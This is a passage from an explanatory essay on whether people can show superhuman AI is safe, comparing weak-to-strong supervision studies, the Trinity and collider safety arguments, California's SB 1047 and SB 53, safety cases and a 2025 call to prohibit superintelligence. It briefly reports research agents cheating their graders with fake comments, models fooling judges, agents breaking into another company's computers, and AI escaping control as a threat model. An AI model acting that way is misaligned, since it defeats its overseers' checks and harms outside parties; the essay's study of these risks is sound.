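Researchers in these experiments nearly always have the right answers. Without those answers, they couldn't calculate the performance gap recovered, and often they wouldn't know when to stop training. In Burns and colleagues' study, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 points on the language questions, but only someone with the right answers could have found that moment. The Claude agents that reached 97% also relied on a score calculated from the right answers.

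Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer can verify a proof that no person could have written, and a clinical trial can show whether an AI's new drug works. People could supervise a superhuman AI fairly well on such tasks, which include a lot of valuable work. But questions such as whether the AI is honest about its plans can't be checked this way. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble recognizing persuasive but unsound arguments in subjective areas than in math.

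The researchers could also usually understand what their models were doing. For example, they could read the solver's fake comments and recognize the trick. A superhuman AI might use tricks that no person would recognize.

Burns and colleagues give two more reasons why their results may look too good. First, a superhuman model that had read a great deal of human writing would be very good at predicting what people would say, so training might teach it to give the answers its supervisors expect, including their mistakes. The large models in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small ones. Second, many of the test questions resemble text that people have already written, so the models had seen people show the abilities that training was supposed to bring out, but nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for an AI to learn from. To test this second worry, they used an old image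 classifier to supervise a newer image model that had never seen any labels. The newer model still did significantly better than its supervisor, so the method doesn't depend entirely on abilities the model has seen people demonstrate.

By 2026 some of the models were better than the researchers at doing research. In Chen and colleagues' study, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise training methods, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. This is an encouraging example of people supervising a more capable system on a narrow task. However, the researchers caught several kinds of cheating and can't know how many other kinds they missed. They also expect future agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

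Kenton and colleagues note that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. That could keep the gap in ability between supervisor and model small, and their experiment would then match the real problem more closely. The evidence on larger gaps is mixed. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language questions and less of it on the chess puzzles. To predict how well people could supervise a superhuman AI, researchers would need to know which of these tasks that supervision resembles. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- and nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, which would at least test models on the mistakes that human supervisors make.

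Finally, the researchers could recover from every failure in these experiments. When the critic overwhelmed the judge, they added a word limit and trained the models again. Yann LeCun expects AI engineers to learn from mistakes in this way. The performance gap recovered is also an average, so it counts a harmless error the same as a disastrous one. An AI that behaved acceptably 99.99% of the time would be an excellent result in any of these studies, but it would still misbehave about 100 times in a million decisions. That might be tolerable if people could undo the damage each time, but not if one of those failures let the AI escape their control for good. Burns and colleagues accept that high scores alone can't give people enough trust in the methods when so much is at stake, and they want researchers to understand when and why the methods work before anyone relies on them.

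## The first atomic bomb and the particle colliders: safety argued before the switch-on

Jet airliners became safe partly because engineers could study the ones that crashed. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb and the large particle colliders could not rely on this method, because some people feared that the first accident would destroy the Earth. The physicists had to argue in advance that no such accident would happen, which is what people worried about superhuman AI want its developers to do.

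### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the explosion fused enough of them, the heat might ignite the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, said in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes that he "didn't believe it from the first minute." He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

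Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller answer in a secret report, which *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nuclei produce the energy and share it with surrounding particles, including electrons. The hot electrons then give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

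Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, two nuclei react whenever they touch, and every reaction releases as much energy as the most productive one. Even then, the air would lose more energy than it produced at every temperature. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". It shrinks as the air gets hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

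A factor of 1.6 is a safer margin than it sounds, because it applies to air tens of thousands of times hotter than the few million degrees that real explosions produced. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have required a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters. In a fireball that large, collisions between the X-rays and hot electrons would have removed still more energy.

The argument still had gaps. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a remote possibility that the air would burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work because their reasoning was complex and had little experimental support. They also wrote the report in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Bethe told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. Teller was a little less sure. He wrote to Enrico Fermi in October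 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had to extrapolate further from what they knew.

In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took measurements showing that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. The decision about Trinity had been made years earlier, but it didn't require the true figure as long as the assumed one was pessimistic enough.

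### Nature's own experiments

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was due to start smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. A year earlier, a letter in Scientific American and an article in the Sunday Times had raised the possibility that it would destroy the planet, and Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three dangers:

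- A black hole might form and swallow the Earth.
- Empty space might turn out to be unstable, like water that has cooled below its freezing point without turning to ice. A violent collision could then start a change to a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- The collisions might create a "strangelet", a small lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, which could convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same.

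They had theoretical arguments against all three. They estimated, for example, that gravity in the collisions would be at least 10^22 times too weak to matter. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, and experts considered each of them unlikely.

They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any machine can reach. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have already happened near enough, and long enough ago, for us to have felt the effects if one had destabilized empty space.

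In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. They calculated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole program of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun, and 10^31 times in the visible universe.

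How much reassurance this gives depends on the number of repetitions. If nature has run an experiment N times and each run had a probability p of disaster, the chance that nothing has gone wrong so far is:

(1 − p)^N, or about e^(−N × p)

If p is exactly 1/N, the chance of survival is about 37%, so survival would not be surprising. The Earth's survival alone therefore can't rule out a one in 100,000 risk from the LHC. The survival of so many stars makes the argument much stronger.

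The physicists also recognized a flaw in the comparison. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps most of its speed and may fly straight through or break up on the way. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can end up nearly at rest and stay in the Earth. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues addressed this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, electrically neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers see many old ones.

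For strangelets, another group had pointed out that cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, which would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. But a strangelet that decayed on its way to a star might still last long enough to do harm on Earth. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) discussed possible flaws in both the lunar and the stellar evidence, but noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that someone could always invent a strangelet that escaped the evidence, writing that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions."

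### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought his colleagues had never seriously asked what risk of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied their upper limits on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths. The supernova argument put the risk from ten years of RHIC at no more than one in 50 million, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious limit from the Moon's survival, one in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000. Kent doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

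These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He complained that the physicists had called such limits reassuring in themselves. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues could only limit the risk to about one in 10,000 under their most cautious assumptions, yet said this left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected.

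Kent later guessed how the mistake had happened. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it could not have survived. But if the risk were one in 10,000, they would have created about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore much stronger evidence against a likely disaster than against an unlikely one.

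The paper that made the supernova argument made a similar mistake when it said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. If each run carried a risk of one in 50 million, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

To find a better limit, Kent looked at British rules for radioactive waste, which don't allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the deaths of six billion people gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year. He put the limit at 10^-22 if future generations count equally.

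The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the world's population. This is a weak objection, since governments routinely compare risks by expected deaths. Kent partly accepted a stronger objection from physicists, that his limits ignore the benefits of the research. Others proposed allowing any risk smaller than the risk of a giant asteroid impact, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

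### When the argument itself is wrong

No safety argument can establish a risk of 10^-15 if there is a much larger chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. This is the problem Chappell raised against Thorstad. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had expressed it as a formula:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

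The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

One estimate of the chance that a safety argument is flawed rests partly on a estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. The supernova argument for RHIC needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

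Experts have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion equal to four to eight million tons of TNT. They had left the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, out of their calculations. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. Even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, any surviving observers would find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. Their upper limit on the risk was still tiny, below 10^-12 per year.

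The formula shows why ever smaller estimates soon stop being useful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the risk of a black hole disaster at the LHC below 10^-40. The table's first two rows use the chances from the example above, and the other two use illustrative chances for an AI company.

| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
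|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful report | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| A report with Mangano's figure | 10^-40 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| AI, for a reader who expects little danger | 1 in a million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| AI, for a reader who expects much more | 1 in a million | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues showed that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument. But an error in the report would not have created any dangerous black holes, and nobody had independent evidence that they existed. This is a good reason to estimate a low probability, but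 it isn't enough to work out how low.

Giving several independent arguments can also reduce the chance that a flaw undermines a safety report's conclusion. The safety case for the LHC did this well. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have caught similar ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. If black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, dangerous ones made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed the white dwarfs, which still exist. The three arguments weren't fully independent, though, because a serious error in basic physics could have undermined more than one.

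### What AI developers don't have

As far as anyone knows, superhuman AI has never existed, so developers have no natural evidence comparable to the Moon or the white dwarfs. Their own models so far are more like colliders running at lower energies. They also have no theory to predict how fast an AI's ability to evade its supervisors will grow compared with their ability to control it. The bomb physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, but they knew the laws that governed heat and radiation.

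Some researchers have begun to write down such a theory. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI's capabilities and people's oversight. In one example, moving enough labor into oversight prevents runaway growth in capabilities, but oversight still doesn't keep pace. The model measures safety by the ratio of oversight to capability, and the paper calls this choice an assumption, "not a theorem about alignment". The paper also recommends measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder, because the outcome depends on that.

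Researchers working on AI control have adopted the policy of exaggerating the danger. They assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards, then test whether the safeguards hold. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still had a safety margin under their worst assumptions, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete safety case based on AI control.

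A skeptic can answer that the physicists had a specific mechanism to examine. Teller named the fuel, the reaction and the source of the heat, so Bethe could check whether it would work. People who fear AI mostly describe a system that outwits us in some way they can't predict. The skeptic says developers can't refute a danger that nobody has specified, and shouldn't have to. Ord and colleagues make a similar allowance for trivial acts. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but since there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

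This is a fair reason not to expect a calculation like the one for the atmosphere. It's a weaker reason for confidence, because a vague danger is harder to rule out as well as harder to establish. The cosmic-ray argument didn't need a specific mechanism, because it covers any disaster a collision could cause, including ones nobody has thought of, provided cosmic rays would have caused it too and we could see the result. AI developers can't use an argument like this to make up for a missing mechanism.

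AI is also less like a pencil than the skeptic suggests, because researchers have already seen parts of a mechanism at work, such as models that learned to fool the judge who graded them and agents that broke into another company's computers. The path from there to a permanent loss of control is still speculative. But the risks cancel out only if going without superhuman AI is about as likely to end in catastrophe as building it, and the skeptic would have to argue for that. Tyler Cowen comes close when he says that AI could protect us from other existential risks, but his argument is about how large those risks are, and the lack of a mechanism doesn't settle that.

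### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate, before they build a superhuman system, the probability that people would lose control of it. He and his co-authors named this probability the "Compton constant". Engels and colleagues recount a story, which they call apocryphal, that Compton supported the Trinity test after he and his colleagues estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere and found it small enough.

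Compton's figure is a poor model for the companies to follow. It comes from an interview he gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Kent, Compton would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, and Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and later suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energies and never gave a probability of disaster.

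The proposal doesn't depend on the anecdote, and the probability could be useful if someone could estimate it. Engels and colleagues show how it would add up over time. Suppose a new system with probability p of escaping control appears at regular intervals, and one escape is enough to lose control for good. The time until there is an even chance of having lost control is:

half-life of control = interval × ln(1/2) ÷ ln(1 − p)

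With one new system a year, the half-life is about 6.6 years if p is 10%, 69 years if p is 1%, and 231,000 years if p is three in a million.

But experts disagree widely about p. Engels and colleagues cite LeCun's view that it is negligible, an estimate of 10% to 20% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Hinton's belief that a loss of control is the likely outcome. The researchers' own oversight games are too simple to decide between these views, and they want to repeat the work in more realistic settings. "Constant" is also a misleading name, because p depends on how developers design, train and test each system, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way whoever builds the bomb. Developers would therefore need a new estimate for each system.

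A company would also have to estimate the chance that its calculation was wrong. Kent thought that experts with no stake in an experiment should take part in assessing its safety, and that everyone should agree on an acceptable risk well in advance. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN. AI companies have much more money at stake than CERN did, and the science that constrains their estimates is less mature.

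Even if a company could honestly report only a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths. A skeptic could reasonably accept that risk, since one good new medicine might save more lives. A 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths.

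## California's SB 1047 and safety cases: making developers show that a model is safe

Brookhaven asked for its safety review after the press had raised the alarm. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have legally required AI developers to make a similar argument for safety. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it in August, and the governor vetoed it a month later. It would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as developers had used for the most advanced models of the time.

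### Ruling out dangerous abilities

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from an AI doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. The developer also had to allow a safety margin and consider what others might do to the model later, such as removing its safeguards.

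One way a developer could make the determination was to conclude that the new model would score lower on every relevant test than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, a developer that made an honest mistake would still have complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model.

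The bill's default assumption was that a very large model might be dangerous, but a developer that couldn't make the determination could usually still train its model with extra precautions. It had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and try again to make the determination. It had to refrain from training only if an "unreasonable risk" remained.

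This burden concerned a model's capabilities, regardless of how well it behaved. A superhuman AI would be able to help somebody build a weapon or attack a power grid, so a developer could not honestly have made a positive safety determination about one. The developer would have had to argue instead that its precautions left no unreasonable risk.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "perpetual catch-22", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), in which developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination. The Chamber was right that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the bill let developers train one without the determination if they took the extra precautions. In June the committee removed the determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption",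 partly for the better reason that it makes little sense to exempt some models completely if models this large are risky enough to regulate.

### From assurance to care

The committee's version would have required developers to have a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing one of the listed disasters. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

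Opponents said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill expressly said reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty.

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and courts already know the reasonable care standard. Brookings expected the change to make the law clearer but less rigorous.

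Assurance requires the developer to have grounds for thinking the model is safe enough, whereas care concerns how the developer behaves. A doctor who gives a dying patient an untested drug may take every reasonable care and still have no idea whether the drug is safe. Similarly, a developer could do everything a careful company would do with a superhuman AI and still have little reason to think that people could control it.

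Wiener could answer that no reasonable person would release such a system, and the bill did forbid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But one factor in judging a developer's care was how its protocol compared with those of similar companies. Although this factor wasn't conclusive, a company could have used it to defend a poor protocol if its competitors' protocols were just as poor.

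| Version | What the developer had to show | If it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | That it could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | Extra precautions, and no training if an unreasonable risk remained |
| June 2024 | That its protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | No release at an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 none without an auditor's certificate |
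| August 2024, as passed | That it had taken "reasonable care" | No release at an unreasonable risk, but fines only after harm or an imminent threat |

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and at 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million, though courts could also award damages. The threat of fines and damages gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it expects to survive, but it doesn't help against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Calvin notes that a court could still have ordered a developer to stop if a violation threatened irreparable injury.

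If a developer and the state disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to release, the attorney general would have had to prove the state's case to get such an order, as the side that sues normally must. Developers would still have had to produce a lot of evidence by recording their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, hiring an independent auditor every year, and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

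Supporters still thought the bill was worthwhile. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its requirements "the bare minimum" and noted that companies claimed to follow similar procedures already. Anthropic had asked for the weaker enforcement, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. This was a serious problem for companies that publish models for anyone to download and modify, since they can't take them back. Brookings mentions that people could strip the safeguards from the leading downloadable models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. That makes the developer's duty much harder to fulfill, but it also gives developers a good reason to make sure a model isn't dangerous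 before publishing it.

### The veto and the demand for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

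If small models can also be dangerous, that is a reason to add them to the law, not to exempt large ones. The point about settings makes sense for a narrow system, such as one that reads X-rays, but is less convincing for a general model, because the same model can plan a dinner for one customer and a cyberattack for another.

Newsom also wrote that a rule for California alone "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and said he had just signed more than a dozen bills about specific, known risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, agreed to help the governor with the next attempt. According to Courthouse News, she said governing AI well requires people to "depend upon scientific evidence".

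In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. This reply is weak because even the best researchers can write a bill without evidence that it is needed.

A better reply comes from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who argued in 2025 that a government that delays transparency rules for lack of evidence also delays getting the evidence. SB 1047 contained several such rules, including requirements to record tests and report incidents. Newsom gave up a way of getting evidence when he vetoed the whole bill, partly for lack of it.

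This reply doesn't justify everything in the bill. A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk is not mainly a way to gather evidence, so its supporters need to show that preventing the harm it might prevent is worth the delay. Newsom had reason to worry about "unnecessarily thwarting" a useful technology. But he asked for evidence only from those who wanted to restrict developers, while developers could release a model without giving the state evidence that it was safe. Ordinary software companies have the same freedom, and the dispute was over whether AI developers should have it too.

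### What California requires instead

Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law mainly requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The legislature had narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

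A developer can fulfill all four duties without showing that its model is safe. It could report that a new model might help someone attack a power grid and still release the model, if its own framework didn't rule this out. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, so it follows the advice of Casper and his co-authors more closely than SB 1047 did. Its weakness is that companies write their own frameworks and assess their own risks.

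In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, while AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits AB 1405 covers, which examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find that a company fully followed its safety protocol without learning whether the protocol works. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

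On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements SB 53 to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

### How a developer could argue that a model is safe

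In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) cite the first version of SB 1047 as an example of a vague requirement and try to explain how a developer could meet such a requirement. They borrow the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if people use it in a particular setting. Six British industries use safety cases.

The developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software that monitor the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model leaving the company's servers. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model. Finally, it estimates the risk from each part of the system alone and from the parts acting together. A regulator or other evaluator compares the total with a limit, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the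 period of use.

The simplest reason to think a model is safe is that it can't cause a catastrophe. To make this inability argument, testers list ways the model or its users might cause one, and design tasks that anyone who could carry out those plans could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, it probably couldn't carry out the plans. For example, a model that can't break into a poorly protected practice network is unlikely to bring down a power company. The argument fails if the model or its users can find a plan the testers missed.

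In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model could do great harm, but claims that monitoring and other safeguards would stop the model even if it tried its best available plan for causing harm.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. The developer tests the model in many different situations and argues that it will behave the same way in use. According to Clymer and colleagues, the two main difficulties are that the model may meet situations unlike the tests and that it may misbehave only on inputs so rare that no tester tries them. The developer also has to show that the model won't stop behaving well once it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.

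In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisors that judge the system to be safe. The developer has to show that these advisors are at least as reliable as human experts and that they give their honest judgment.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue first that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe, then that control measures would prevent one, then that the models are trustworthy, and eventually to defer to AI advisors. The inability argument would fail for superhuman AI, because a system better than people at nearly all cognitive work would also be better at finding weaknesses in computers. The control argument might hold for a while, but human testers would have to think of every plan available to an opponent that plans better than they do. Trustworthiness and deference don't require the model to be weak, but deference still requires somebody to establish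 first that the advisors are trustworthy.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in one of its models. The model may not have that capability, but an inability argument requires the developer to rule it out. OpenAI now has to rely on control or trustworthiness arguments for the dangers that come with that level of hacking ability. Neither kind of argument looked secure at the time, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

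Safeguards have to be much more reliable once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of a catastrophic attack. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of one, and that if it is, it will try and the safeguards will fail 5% of the time. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which just meets the example limit. If the model is certainly capable, the risk rises to 5%, and the safeguards would have to fail 50 times less often to bring it back to 0.1%.

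Clymer and colleagues rate their examples of these arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful AI. No example gets the highest rating on all three.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that 30 years of successful flying meant it was safe anyway. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. This would make someone responsible for looking for what the developer missed, and people who fear a model would have to explain how it could cause harm.

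### Affirmative safety

Clymer and David Krueger, who helped write *Safety Cases*, also helped write *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which proposes requiring such arguments by law. It argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep each kind of risk below a limit set by a regulator, rather than rely on a lack of clear evidence of danger.

Other industries already do this. The United States, for example, limits the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. An international standard for electronic safety systems calls a failure "incredible" only if its chance is below one in ten million a year. Regulators often require evidence of safety even for baby cribs. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had eroded the shuttle's seals on earlier flights without destroying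 it, and Feynman warned that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem.

These precedents show that the burden of showing safety is fair and workable when people know how to meet it. Reactor designers can use records of how often pumps and valves fail, and a crib maker can load a crib until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable records or tests for a system more capable than they are.

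Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of one in 100,000 for the risk that AI escapes human control. They don't say whether the limit applies per year or per model, which makes a large difference if companies release dozens of models.

Testing alone could hardly establish a figure this low. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its developer can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per test is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way even when it detected that it was being tested.

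Wasil and colleagues therefore want developers to show that they understand both how a model behaves and what happens inside it. They admit that in 2024 nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and that research on models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

Like Yampolskiy's demand for proof, a law requiring a safety case for superhuman AI would currently have much the same effect as the prohibition some campaigners want, because nobody yet knows how to make such a case. Supporters of the law would need to justify the loss of benefits in the meantime. But a limit of one in 100,000 leaves room for error, and better research might allow a developer to meet it. Developers of weaker models can also still use inability arguments.

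## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 proposals to slow down

More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, published on October 22, 2025. They "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. By superintelligence they mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to superhuman AI. They don't oppose AI in general. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute praises AI tools that help people solve pressing problems.

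The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This mix shows that the worry crosses political lines, but most of these people know no more about AI than the audience in Toronto did.

This prohibition could begin without anyone showing that superintelligence is dangerous, but it would end only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe. The signatories therefore place the burden of proof on the people who want to build it. Experts disagree so much today that neither side could produce a consensus for its view, so the choice of who must produce one decides whether development is allowed.

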